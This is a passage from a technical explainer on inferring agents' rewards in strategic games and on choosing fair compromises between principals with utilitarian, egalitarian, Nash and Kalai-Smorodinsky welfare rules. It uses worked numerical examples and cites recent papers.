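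Whether this matters depends on what the leader wants. Suppose the leader earns 1 whenever the follower picks b1, plus 0.2 whenever the leader plays a2. In the first case, the leader should always play a2, which earns it 0.93 a round, compared with 0.73 for a1. In the second case, always playing a2 earns it only 0.21, so it should stay with a1.

Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, build their theory on this kind of loss. Instead of asking whether the observer can recover the exact reward function, they ask whether a leader that plays its best policy for the estimated reward will do nearly as well as one that knows the true reward. They call this strategic identifiability, and they measure failure by the Stackelberg sub-optimality

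SubOpt(μ) = max J(μ*) − J(μ)

where J(μ) is what the leader earns once the follower has responded to μ, and the maximum runs over all policies μ*. A leader that mistakes the second case above for the first has a sub-optimality of 0.52, while the opposite mistake costs 0.2.

They prove that a leader who observes only a single pair of policies cannot always guarantee low sub-optimality. For any fixed leader policy, they construct two followers that respond to it identically but against which the leader's best policies are opposite. Suppose the fixed policy is an even mix of a1 and a2. The first follower prefers b1 by 0.5 when the leader plays a1 and prefers b2 by 0.5 when it plays a2. The second has the reverse preferences. Against the even mix, both are indifferent and choose b1 or b2 with equal probability. If the leader gets 1 for each b1 and η = 1, always playing a1 gets it 0.62 on average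 against the first follower and 0.38 against the second, and always playing a2 swaps these payoffs. Whatever the leader plays, its sub-optimality against the two followers adds up to 0.24, so it is at least 0.12 against one of them, however long the leader has observed the original pair.

This is a worst case, because the construction tailors the followers to the policy the leader used. With other rewards, a fixed policy may reveal enough, but the observer usually can't tell from the data which case applies. Bergerault and colleagues also cite a result by Freihaut and Ramponi that an observer of equilibrium behaviour can't always tell even whether a game is cooperative or competitive.

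### Choosing informative probes

A leader that can vary its policy can design its own experiments, and some are much more informative than others. If the leader in the example played a2 in only 1% of rounds, the follower would pick b1 72% of the time in the second case instead of 73%, and an observer would need thousands of rounds to notice the difference. Always playing a2 would quickly show which action the follower prefers in that case, but not how strongly, because the follower would pick b1 less than 1% of the time, leaving the observer almost no mistakes to count.

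The Fisher information measures how much one observation is expected to narrow down an unknown number. If the leader plays a2 with probability q and the follower then picks b1 with probability p, the information about the payoff difference at a2 is η²q²p(1 − p). In the second case, this is about 0.026 for an even mix and 0.0066 for always playing a2. One round of the even mix therefore gives about as much information as four rounds of always playing a2.

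The algorithm of Bergerault and colleagues generalises this calculation. It assumes that the follower's reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the joint action, with unknown weights, and it works as follows:

1. The leader starts with a warm-up, a planned set of policies that covers every direction in which the weights could differ and still affect the follower's choices.
2. The algorithm finds the weights that make the observed responses most likely under the softmax formula.
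3. Using these weights, it calculates the Fisher information each possible policy would provide, and it counts information for more where past rounds have provided little.
4. The leader plays the policy with the highest score, observes one response, and returns to step 2.
5. After K such rounds, the leader computes its best policy for the final estimate.

With high probability, the sub-optimality of that policy is at most on the order of d/√K, ignoring logarithmic factors. In general, no algorithm can improve on the dependence on K. Bergerault and colleagues construct a game in which every algorithm has an average sub-optimality of at least (R/44)·√(d/K), where R is the leader's largest payoff, d is at least 32 and K is at least 4d. Only one of the leader's d actions in that game makes the follower slightly more likely to do what the leader wants, and the leader can't test them all thoroughly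 at once. Halving this lower bound takes four times as many rounds. The bound is small (0.0023R when d = 32 and K = 3,200), so it is more useful for judging how fast the leader can learn than how much it should expect to lose.

The weak part of the guarantee is the warm-up, whose required length grows exponentially with η and the size of the weights because a decisive follower makes few revealing mistakes. For the poaching experiment described next, the main term of the formula is roughly 100,000 rounds. The experimenters used either 50 warm-up rounds or none, and the choice made little difference.

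That experiment simulates rangers and poachers in Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, using a map of animal values based on recorded elephant movements. The rangers choose among 23 patrol schedules and the poachers among 23 locations. If a patrol covers a fraction c of a location with value v, the location is worth v(1 − ⅔c) to a poacher, so full coverage removes two thirds of its value. The algorithm knows v and c but has to learn from up to 1,600 poacher choices how they affect the reward.

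Over 50 runs, active probing did about as well on average on the original patrol objective as the best method that used observations of an expert leader, even though it had no such observations. It did better when the rangers reused the learned reward for ten new objectives, such as protecting particular areas. It also beat random probing. The simulated poachers followed the softmax formula exactly, with the η and features that the algorithm assumed. The experiment therefore didn't test the method on poachers who behave differently.

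A second simulation shows why a leader shouldn't always play the action that looks best so far. One action earns the leader 1 if the follower responds with b2, and every other action earns 0.75 for certain. The follower would pick b2 88% of the time, but a leader that initially believes the follower is indifferent expects b2 only 50% of the time, so it chooses a certain 0.75. None of these safe actions affects the follower's reward, so the leader never discovers its error. A leader that probed actively found the informative action quickly, and its advantage over one that probed at random grew with the number of safe actions.

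### Separating self-interest from altruism

Even a well-estimated reward function can be misleading about motives. A cook who passes an onion to a colleague may like passing onions, or may care about the colleague. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, represent this by splitting each agent's reward into an intrinsic part rᵢ and a concern for the other members of its group:

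Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ · (average of the others' intrinsic rewards)

An agent with altruism level λ = 0 is selfish, one with λ = 1 gives the others' average welfare as much weight as its own, and one with a negative λ wants to harm them. Suppose a cook values passing an onion to a colleague at 1. The cook could be selfish, with an intrinsic reward of 1 for passing, or could have λ = 0.5 and a colleague who gains 2. If a new colleague has no use for onions, only the selfish cook will keep passing them.

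In games with several states, another ambiguity remains even if the observer knows every λ. Adding a bonus for entering a state and subtracting it, adjusted for discounting, when the agent leaves doesn't change the best policy. A different partner changes how the state moves, so the same bonus may no longer cancel out. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that if each agent appears in two groups in which the state moves differently enough, the observer can recover every λ exactly and every intrinsic reward up to a constant. The proof assumes that the agents are in a softmax equilibrium and know each other's intrinsic rewards, and that each agent has the same λ towards everyone else. For three agents who play in pairs, observing all three pairs can be enough.

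Their preferred algorithm first infers which policies could have produced the behaviour. It then favours rewards under which each of these policies is close to a softmax response to the others. They tested it on random three-player games with four agents to choose from, and on a simulated kitchen in which two of three slightly antisocial cooks work each shift. In the kitchen they also replaced one cook with an agent that was meant to help or hinder the other by a chosen amount, and compared the remaining cook's payoff with what it would have been if that agent had known the true rewards. An error of 1 corresponds to random guessing:

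| Method | Error in λ, random games | Error in λ, kitchen | Error in cook's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their method, several groups | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.025 |
| Their method, one group | 0.352 | 0.076 | 0.330 |
| Earlier method (MAMQL), one group | 0.855 | 0.080 | 0.450 |

With the earlier method, making the new agent more altruistic did not help the remaining cook and sometimes made things worse, because the agent was trying to satisfy the wrong wishes. This is a practical reason to separate the two parts of the reward before using it to build an assistant.

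Villin and Dimitrakakis also tried computing a softmax equilibrium for each candidate reward and comparing it with the data. Having several groups helped this method less. In the random games, its error in λ fell from 0.059 with one group to 0.040 with several. The method became less reliable with four players, and it can have problems when a game has more than one softmax equilibrium, as the two-letter coordination game does when η = 5, where it has three.

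### Learning from recommendations

A route-guidance service can recommend routes and see which drivers ignore them, but it can't choose a policy in the drivers' game. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (Alanqary, Baba and colleagues, 2026) studies a moderator in this position. The moderator announces a probability for each joint action, draws one, and privately tells each agent its part, like the device in a correlated equilibrium. Each recommendation changes what an agent believes the others will do, so the moderator can learn about the agent's preferences by varying its recommendations and seeing which ones the agent follows.

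What the moderator learns depends on how the agents deviate. A best-responding agent always switches to its best action. In the quantal-response model of Alanqary and colleagues, an agent may switch to any action that is at least as good as the recommended one. The moderator records only which switches ever occur, so it doesn't need to know η. In this example, the last two rows are alternative payoffs for action c:

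| Agent's payoff | Other plays L | Other plays R |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 |
| b | −1 | 3 |
| c, first game | −4 | 4 |
| c, second game | −10 | 6 |

Let x be the probability that the other agent plays R. In both games the best action is a when x is below 0.25, b when x is between 0.25 and 0.75, and c when x is above 0.75. A best-responding agent therefore behaves identically in the two games, whatever the moderator recommends. But c is better than a when x is above 0.5 in the first game, and only when x is above 0.625 in the second. If the moderator recommends a when x = 0.6, a quantal responder will sometimes switch to c in the first game but never in the second. This difference matters for predicting what the agent would do if b became unavailable.

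Alanqary and colleagues prove that quantal responses identify each agent's payoffs up to a positive affine transformation, for almost all games without weakly dominated actions (actions that another action always equals or beats). The responses leave undetermined only a positive factor that multiplies all of an agent's payoffs and an added constant that depends only on what the others do. The moderator finds each crossing point by repeated halving, so ten steps locate it to within a thousandth of the initial range. With n agents, at most m actions each and M joint actions, learning the game to precision ε takes a number of recommendation schemes proportional to n·m·M·log(1/ε). For ten agents with three actions each, n·m·M is about 1.8 million, and the moderator has to repeat each scheme often enough to be fairly sure that a deviation never occurs.

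A moderator that only wants agents to follow its advice doesn't need to learn their full payoffs. Alanqary and colleagues give an algorithm for which the agents' total incentive to deviate over T rounds grows at most in proportion to n·M·log T. The algorithm also works with best-responding agents, whose behaviour may never reveal their full payoffs.

### Watching an agent that is still learning

All of these methods assume that the observed agent already knows what is good for it. Suppose a learner's true rewards for two actions are 1 and 0, but it believes they are reversed until it corrects itself after 100 rounds. With η = 1, it picks the better action 27% of the time before the correction and 73% afterwards. After 400 rounds, it has picked the better action about 62% of the time overall, and the logarithm formula estimates the difference in rewards as 0.47 instead of 1. After 10,000 rounds,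 the estimate is 0.98.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask when such errors disappear. If the learner's choices approach a softmax policy for its true rewards, and it keeps trying every action often enough, the observer can estimate those rewards from how often it chooses each action overall, with an average error that shrinks towards zero. A different assumption is that the learner has no regret, meaning that its average loss compared with the best fixed action shrinks towards zero. A softmax learner doesn't normally meet this condition, because it never stops making mistakes. The observer can find out which action is best for a learner with no regret, but not how good the others are. For example, a learner that always picks the same action has no regret if that action gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0, and also if all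 actions give the same reward.

These results concern one learner in a fixed environment. In a game, the leader's policy also changes, so a shift in the follower's behaviour could come from its learning or from its response to the leader. A designer can reduce this confusion by having the leader repeat earlier policies, because a different response to the same policy means the follower has changed.

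### Acting on an uncertain estimate

A robot that shares control of a machine with a person can't wait for thousands of observations. Bianchin, Lefringhausen and Hirche (2026), in *Online Bayesian Learning of Agent Behavior in Differential Games*, update an estimate after every measurement. A differential game is one in which the state changes continuously, for example the position of an object that two agents are moving. Assuming that the players are close to a Nash equilibrium, they write the conditions for optimal play as linear equations in the unknown weights of each player's objective. With normally distributed errors, each update is then simple:

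new estimate = old estimate + gain × (measurement − prediction)

The gain is larger when the old estimate is less certain. For example, a weight might have a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 4. If a direct measurement with error variance 1 gives 2, the gain is 4/5, the new estimate is 1.6 and its variance is 0.8. The computer needs to store only the current estimate and its uncertainty, not the history.

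Bianchin and colleagues turn this uncertainty into a forecast by drawing many possible objectives from the current distribution, simulating the motion under each and taking the range of results. For one quantity at one future moment, 130 simulations are enough to be 99% confident that the range covers at least 95% of the distribution. A controller can then choose actions that are safe across the whole range. But the guarantee covers only uncertainty about the weights. If the person's behavior is far from an equilibrium, the real motion can leave the range much more often.

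A cautious range isn't always the best guide to action. In the earlier example with a1 and a2, the leader should compare expected payoffs. Always playing a2 earns it 0.93 in the first case and 0.21 in the second, while a1 earns 0.73 in both. It should switch to a2 only if the probability of the first case is above 72%. At even odds it should stay with a1, unless it will play enough rounds to recover what it loses by testing. Testing with ten rounds of the even mix lowers its expected total payoff by about 2. If those rounds reveal which case holds, it gains 0.2 a round in the first case, or 0.1 on average, so it recovers the loss after about 20 more rounds. Bergerault and colleagues ignore such losses and count only the quality of the final policy, whereas the measure used by Alanqary and colleagues counts every round.

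### When the observed agent knows

The guarantees for active probing assume that the follower responds to the current policy and ignores how the leader will use its response. A follower that looks ahead may hide its reward, for the same reason that people misstate their preferences to a shared assistant and negotiators bluff about prices.

In the second case of the example, the follower wants the leader to play a2, because b2 then gives it a payoff of 5. It can bring this about by imitating a follower from the first case. During ten test rounds with the even mix, it picks b1 73% of the time instead of 12%, which lowers its payoff by about 1.2 a round, or 12 in total. The leader concludes that it is in the first case and switches to a2. If the follower then stops imitating, it gets almost 5 a round, compared with 0.73 if the leader had stayed with a1, and makes up its loss in three rounds.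 The leader gets 0.21 a round. More test rounds would increase the follower's loss but would not expose the deception, because the follower's choices match the first case exactly.

The leader can protect itself by continuing to watch after the test and going back to a1 if the share of b1 falls. The follower then has to keep picking b1 73% of the time to keep the leader at a2. This still earns the follower about 1.3 a round, more than the 0.73 it would get at a1, and the leader earns the 0.93 it expected. The leader never learns the true reward, but it doesn't need to as long as the follower keeps picking b1 that often. The arrangement can break down when the follower knows which round is the last, since it then has no reason to pretend in that round.

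## Choosing a compromise between conflicting objectives

A designer who knows every agent's reward function still has to decide which joint policy the agents should aim for. Stastny and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an uneven version of the concert game:

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Going together to either concert is still a Pareto-optimal equilibrium, and the agents still rank the two differently. In the symmetric game, a shared coin toss was the natural compromise because the agents were in the same position. Here, they could choose Bach because it gives a higher total payoff (5 instead of 4), or Stravinsky because neither agent then earns less than 2. If they share a random device, they can also go to Bach with probability w and to Stravinsky otherwise, which gives the row agent an expected payoff of 2 + 2w and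 the column agent 2 − w.

### Four rules

Let gᵢ = Jᵢ − dᵢ be agent i's gain, meaning its expected return minus what it gets at the disagreement point, which here is 0 for both agents. Let bᵢ be the largest gain that agent i could get from any joint policy that leaves nobody below the disagreement point. The literature mostly discusses four welfare functions:

| Rule | What it maximises | Choice in this game | Payoffs |
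|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | J₁ + J₂ | Bach | 4, 1 |
| Egalitarian | min(g₁, g₂) | Stravinsky | 2, 2 |
| Nash | g₁ × g₂ | Fair coin toss | 3, 1.5 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | min(g₁/b₁, g₂/b₂) | Fair coin toss | 3, 1.5 |

The utilitarian rule counts a unit of payoff the same whoever receives it. Someone who did not know which of the two friends they would be might well prefer this rule, since they would expect a payoff of 2.5 at Bach and 2 at Stravinsky. The egalitarian rule, which Ehud Kalai derived from axioms in 1977, makes the smaller gain as large as possible.

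*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) derives the rule of maximizing the product of the agents' gains. In the concert game, this product is (2 + 2w)(2 − w) = 4 + 2w − 2w², which is largest at w = 1/2, a fair coin. At that point, a slight change in w raises one agent's gain by the same percentage as it lowers the other's. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) proposes giving each agent the same fraction of its maximum possible gain, and making that fraction as large as possible. The row agent can gain at most 4 and the column agent at most 2, so this rule also selects the fair coin, which gives each agent 75% of its maximum.

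### What each rule guarantees

Theorists compare such rules by which axioms, or general properties, they satisfy. The table below covers two agents who can randomise between outcomes. It mostly follows the survey by Kıbrıs (2008), *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*.

| Axiom | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | Yes | Weak form only | Yes | Yes |
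| Impartiality (swapping the agents' names changes nothing) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independence of payoff scale | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Resource monotonicity | No | Yes | No | Weak form only |

The egalitarian rule can miss an improvement that helps one agent without hurting the other. If the options are (1, 1) and (3, 1), the smaller gain is 1 in both, so the rule doesn't favor the second. Stastny and colleagues therefore apply it only to Pareto-optimal outcomes.

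Nash proved that his rule is the only one with the first four properties. The concert game illustrates most of the proof. Halving the row agent's payoffs turns (4, 1) and (2, 2) into (2, 1) and (1, 2), which makes the game symmetric. An impartial and Pareto-optimal rule must choose the fair coin toss in this symmetric game, so a rule that also doesn't depend on the scale of each agent's payoffs must choose it in the original game.

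For games without this hidden symmetry, Nash first rescales the payoffs so that the largest product falls at (1, 1). No possible outcome then has a sum above 2, because some mixture of it with (1, 1) would have a product above 1. He next enlarges the set of outcomes to a symmetric region with sums of at most 2, where impartiality and Pareto optimality select (1, 1). Finally, he removes the added outcomes. The rule still selects (1, 1), because independence of irrelevant alternatives means that removing outcomes it did not choose leaves its choice unchanged.

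Kalai and Smorodinsky objected to that last step and replaced the axiom. Their rule responds to outcomes that nobody will choose. Suppose a third concert is worth 0 to the row agent and 3 to the column agent if they go together. The other three rules give the same compromises as before. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, the column agent's maximum gain rises from 2 to 3, so the compromise moves to (2.4, 1.8), which gives each agent 60% of its maximum.

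Resource monotonicity requires that no agent loses when the possibilities improve. Suppose the column agent comes to enjoy Stravinsky more, so that meeting there pays (2, 4) instead of (2, 2). The row agent's expected payoff then changes as follows:

| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 4 | 2 |
| Egalitarian | 2 | 2.8 |
| Nash | 3 | 2.33 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 3 | 2.8 |

Only the egalitarian rule protects the row agent. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives a weaker guarantee: an agent can't lose from an improvement that leaves the other agent's best possible gain unchanged. Such guarantees matter while agents are still learning, because training keeps producing better joint policies, and an agent that expects to lose from one has a reason not to help find it.

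(Published tables differ on this rule. Stastny and colleagues credit it with full resource monotonicity, which the example contradicts. Garrido-Merchán lists it as dependent on scale, but dividing by bᵢ cancels any factor.)

### When the scale is arbitrary

Suppose now that the column agent's developer multiplies all its payoffs by three, so that Bach pays (4, 3) and Stravinsky (2, 6).

| Rule | Probability of Bach, original | Probability of Bach, tripled | New payoffs |
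|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 0 | 2, 6 |
| Egalitarian | 0 | 0.8 | 3.6, 3.6 |
| Nash | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3, 4.5 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3, 4.5 |

The utilitarian rule switches to Stravinsky because the total there is now 8, against 7 for Bach. The egalitarian rule moves most of the way to Bach because the column agent now looks better off. With a factor of four or more, the two rules have completely swapped choices. The product triples for every w, so the same w still maximizes it, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky fractions don't change.

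Tripling the rewards doesn't change either friend's preferences. An agent trained on the tripled rewards has the same best policy against every partner as before, and Nash points out that a utility function u represents the same preferences as au + b for any positive a. Developers often rescale rewards to keep training stable. Under the utilitarian rule, rescaling can change which friend's preferred outcome is chosen, so a developer who understands this has an incentive to make their agent's rewards large. Under the egalitarian rule, the incentive is to make them small. If the row agent's developer divided that agent's payoffs by four, the friends would go to Bach every time.

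Estimating rewards from behaviour doesn't supply a common scale either, because an agent that makes few mistakes looks the same as one that has strong preferences. A planner that added these estimates would favour the agent that makes fewer mistakes. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules avoid this error, but they still require knowing each agent's gain over the disagreement point, which its responses may not reveal.

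A common fix is to divide each agent's payoffs by its best possible gain before adding them. In the original concert game, this gives (1, 0.5) for Bach and (0.5, 1) for Stravinsky, so they tie. The fix also makes the sum depend on irrelevant alternatives. Adding the third concert, which only the column agent likes, breaks the tie in favour of Bach.

The scale of the payoffs is sometimes meaningful, as when both principals count in euros. If they can also pay each other, Nash's solution is to maximise the total profit and split it equally. If the concert payoffs were in euros, the friends would go to Bach and the row player would pay the other 1.50, leaving each with 2.50. The egalitarian and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules give the same result. The utilitarian rule also picks Bach but doesn't specify how the friends divide the money.

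### Where Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky part

The outcome under either rule stays the same when a developer multiplies a reward function by a constant, but changes when the function's shape does. Suppose two agents divide one unit of some good. The first is risk-neutral, with a payoff equal to its share, x. The second's payoff is √(1 − x), so it prefers half for certain to an even chance of the whole. If they fail to agree, both get nothing.

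The Nash rule maximises x√(1 − x). Setting the derivative to zero gives 2(1 − x) = x, so the first agent receives 2/3 and the payoffs are 0.667 and 0.577. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, each agent's best possible gain is 1, so the payoffs must be equal. That requires x = √(1 − x), or x² + x − 1 = 0, and the first agent receives 0.618. (The egalitarian rule gives the same answer here, and the utilitarian rule gives the first agent 0.75.)

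Under all four rules, the risk-averse agent gets less than half. Kıbrıs reports a general result from 1981 that, under both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rules, an agent does better when its opponent becomes more risk-averse. The risk-averse agent therefore has a reason to hide its risk aversion. If it claims that its payoff is 1 − x, the Nash rule splits the good equally, and its true payoff rises from 0.577 to 0.707.

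Preprocessing a trained agent's reward by taking its logarithm or clipping it at some maximum can change the bargain even under the scale-free rules.

### Choosing the disagreement point

In the bracket trade, the Nash rule sets a price of 80, halfway between the two companies' limits of 60 and 100. If the rival supplier's offer of 90 replaces 100 as the upper limit, the price drops to 75, although nobody buys from the rival. If the buying agent invents a rival offer of 80, the price drops to 70, and the selling agent gets 5 less than it would have with the real offer.

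An agent can also gain by making disagreement worse for its partner. The next table gives the probability of Bach in the concert game for three disagreement points. In the middle column, the row agent would earn 1 on its own. In the last column, the row agent can make the column agent lose 1 if they don't agree.

| Rule | Fallback (0, 0) | Fallback (1, 0) | Fallback (0, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 1 | 1 |
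| Egalitarian | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Nash | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.6 |

Under the Nash rule, the row agent can get its favourite concert every time by threatening to reduce the column agent's payoff by 1, and it never has to carry out the threat. If developers train agents on the bargains they obtain, and the agents' own behaviour determines the fallback outcome, training will tend to reward policies that harm the other agent when talks fail.

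The utilitarian rule is immune to threats because it ignores the disagreement point, but for the same reason it can choose an outcome that an agent would reject. If the column agent could earn 1.5 by itself, the utilitarian choice of Bach would leave it with only 1. As Kıbrıs notes, any single agent can block an agreement, and the column agent would do so to get the 1.5. A designer can prevent this by considering only outcomes that give every agent at least its fallback.

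One way to set the disagreement point is to let the agents train selfishly and use whatever returns they reach. In the prisoner's dilemma this gives (1, 1), which leaves room for both agents to improve. In the concert game, selfish training may well settle on one of the two concerts. If it settles on Bach, the disagreement point is (4, 1) and no change can benefit both agents, so the outcome depends on the random seed instead of the welfare function. Principals should therefore explicitly agree on the disagreement point before training, and state whether it is a status quo, a verified outside offer or the result of a particular training run.

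### Optimising each rule over policies

The utilitarian rule is the easiest to optimize because the sum of two expected returns is the expected return of the summed rewards. A planner that controls both agents can therefore give r₁ + r₂ to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The same method works for a weighted sum with any fixed weights.

The other rules do not break up this way. Suppose the friends go to two concerts and their payoffs add up without discounting:

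| Two evenings | Total payoffs | Product of the totals | Sum of the nightly products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bach twice | 8, 2 | 16 | 8 |
| Stravinsky twice | 4, 4 | 16 | 8 |
| One of each | 6, 3 | 18 | 8 |

An agent rewarded each evening with that evening's product would have no reason to prefer any of the three plans. The product of the totals is highest for the plan with one of each, so the best choice on the second evening depends on what happened on the first, even if the state of the game is otherwise the same. The minimum has the same problem. If each action gives rewards of either (1, 0) or (0, 1), the minimum is 0 at every step, but alternating between the two raises both totals.

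Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that if a single per-step reward ranks all policies in the same order as some rule for combining several objectives, then a weighted sum of the original rewards does too. This is a counterpart of John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem on utilitarian aggregation. No per-step reward can rank policies by their lowest-scoring objective, unless the same objective is always the lowest. The theorem concerns the ranking of all policies. For any single deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, a designer can still write a reward that makes it optimal, but would have to know the policy first.

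Searching over weights doesn't help in the concert game, because no choice of weights makes the fair coin the single best policy. With weights of 1/3 for the row agent and 2/3 for the column agent, both concerts and every mixture of them score 2. With any other weights, one of the two concerts scores higher than every other policy.

A learner can still maximise the product if the weights change as it learns. The logarithm of the product has the same maximum as the product itself, and its gradient is

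∇J₁/g₁ + ∇J₂/g₂

so each update is a weighted sum in which an agent counts for more when its gain is small. Suppose the friends currently go to Bach with probability 0.9, which gives gains of 3.8 and 1.1. Raising w adds 2 to the row agent's return and takes 1 from the column agent's for each unit of change. The gradient is 2/3.8 − 1/1.1 ≈ −0.38, so w falls towards 0.5.

This breaks down when a gain is negative. The logarithm is then undefined, and the raw product can rank a bad outcome above a good one. An outcome that leaves both agents 3 below their fallbacks has a product of 9, twice the 4.5 of the fair coin. Foglia, Pisani and Colao (2026), in *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA*, replace each gain g with (1/κ)·log(1 + exp(κg)), which is always positive. With their setting of κ = 5, a gain of 1 becomes about 1.001 and a gain of −0.5 becomes about 0.016, so training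 still pushes the negative gain upwards. However, the rule depends on scale again when gains are close to zero. Foglia and colleagues take the disagreement point from a first phase of competitive training. They report better results than three established optimisers, but their main test trained one network to solve a physics equation in three regions, so it provides little evidence about rival principals.

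For the egalitarian rule, the learner can repeatedly shift weight towards whichever agent currently gains least. The gradient jumps when the two gains cross, so small steps are advisable. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule works the same way with gains divided by bᵢ, which the designer must first estimate with a separate training run for each agent. A poor run can reduce that agent's return in the compromise. If the row agent's run finds a best return of 3 instead of 4, the compromise moves from (3, 1.5) to about (2.57, 1.71).

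Everything above applies the welfare function to expected returns. A designer who wants every episode to be fair has to calculate the welfare of each episode and then average the results. The choice between these two methods is the same as the kitchen robot's choice between stocking up and baking every evening. In the one-evening concert game, the product is 4 at either concert, so the coin toss also averages 4 and is no better than choosing either concert outright.

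In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022) average the welfare from each episode, because a policy can look fair in expectation even if every episode leaves some user with nothing. They show that maximising the average Nash product (in the form of a geometric mean) is computationally hard even when the environment contains no randomness. They prove this by treating the division of indivisible objects as a Markov decision process in which each state is an object and each action gives it to someone. No efficient algorithm can come arbitrarily close to the best division in every case, unless P = NP.

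In Nash's own small example of this kind of problem, Bill and Jack own nine objects between them and have no money. There are 512 ways to distribute the objects, and each additional object would double that number. The trade that maximizes the product of their gains gives Bill a gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5, for a product of 60. Letting Bill keep his ball would raise the total gain from 17 to 18 but lower the product to 56.

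Fan and colleagues propose a practical algorithm called Welfare Q-learning. For each state and action, it stores a list of estimated future returns, one per user. To choose an action, the agent adds the rewards each user has already received to these estimates and takes the action with the highest welfare. In two simulated environments, this beat the best fixed weights, the best mixture of policies that each served one user, and the same learned estimates used without past rewards. Fan and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges, but the hardness result suggests that it won't find a near-optimal policy quickly in every environment.

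### Which rule to use

The utilitarian rule makes sense when payoffs share a unit and the winners can compensate the losers, or when the same parties meet so often that their losses even out. Without compensation, it can leave one party with nothing. Fan and colleagues note that it ranks payoffs of (10, 0) above (4, 4). They imagine a delivery company whose agent neglects some districts. When the engineers raise the weights for those districts, the agent starts to neglect others. One would expect this from fixed weights because they favour extreme outcomes.

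The egalitarian rule also needs comparable payoffs, and it accepts any loss to the better-off agent for the smallest gain to the other. For example, it would choose (1.1, 1.1) over (100, 1). The best argument for it is resource monotonicity, which means the parties have no reason to block improvements. This may matter a lot in a long collaboration where nobody yet knows what the agents will be able to do.

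For companies with no common unit, the choice is between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules. An advantage of the Nash rule is that its result is close to what self-interested parties would reach anyway. If two agents take turns proposing how to divide a unit, and each rejection shrinks what remains by a factor δ, the first proposer gets 1/(1 + δ). This share is 0.526 for δ = 0.9 and 0.5025 for δ = 0.99, so it approaches the Nash rule's equal split as the agents become more patient. However, because the Nash rule imitates bargaining, its result also reflects the parties' bargaining power, including their power to threaten.

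The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule's choice changed less in response to the threat in the concert game, but the rule gives weight to an agent's best case even when that case will never happen. Stastny and colleagues give the example of two equilibria with payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11) to the row and column agents, and call the second unreasonable. The utilitarian and Nash rules choose the first, while the egalitarian rule chooses the second with probability 1/3, so that both agents expect about 10.33. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule chooses the second with probability about 0.09. Compared with always choosing the first, this lowers the row agent's expected payoff by 8% and raises the column agent's by less than 1%.

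The Nash rule is probably the better default for two principals who can verify each other's fallbacks, because it doesn't require estimating each principal's best case and its gradient is simple. Kalai-Smorodinsky is safer when threats are a serious worry. Both principals need to adopt the same rule in either case, because agents trained on different welfare functions may fail to agree.

A developer should record each agent's gain separately during training, whatever rule they use to choose a compromise. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Xu and Luo, 2026) shows that an average over parties can improve while one of them loses badly. It studies problems such as drone routing, where a regulator wants safety and an operator wants low costs, and scores solutions by a Nash product rather than an average. Gains of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same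 average as two gains of 0.5, but their product is 0.09 instead of 0.25.

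## Building one system for several people who disagree

The manufacturer and the supplier could also replace their separate agents with one that they buy together to plan orders and deliveries for both. A couple with one household robot is in the same position, and so are the many people whose judgments go into training one language model. A single policy decides everything in these cases, so nobody has to reach an equilibrium. But the principals must settle on that policy before they switch the agent on, when they may still disagree about what it will find.

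### Harsanyi's theorem

If the principals share the same beliefs and differ only in their utility functions, the form of a good policy is simple. A policy π is Pareto-optimal exactly when there are positive weights w₁ and w₂ for which it maximises

w₁·E[U₁; π] + w₂·E[U₂; π]

where Uⱼ is the utility that principal j assigns to the whole course of events. The reason is the same as for the Pareto-Nash equilibrium: the achievable pairs of expected utilities form a polytope, and for each of its efficient points some set of positive weights makes that point the best.

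This is a version of a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. He assumed that a group and all its members rank gambles by expected utility, and that the group is indifferent whenever every member is. He proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so the principals must still choose them with a welfare function or by negotiating. It implies that the weights stay fixed, whatever the agent observes later.

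### Betting on the colour of a cake

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that fixed weights are no longer enough when the principals hold different beliefs. In its example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour, and each knows what the other believes.

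If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it instead gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27. Bob also expects 27 by his own beliefs, so both prefer this policy.

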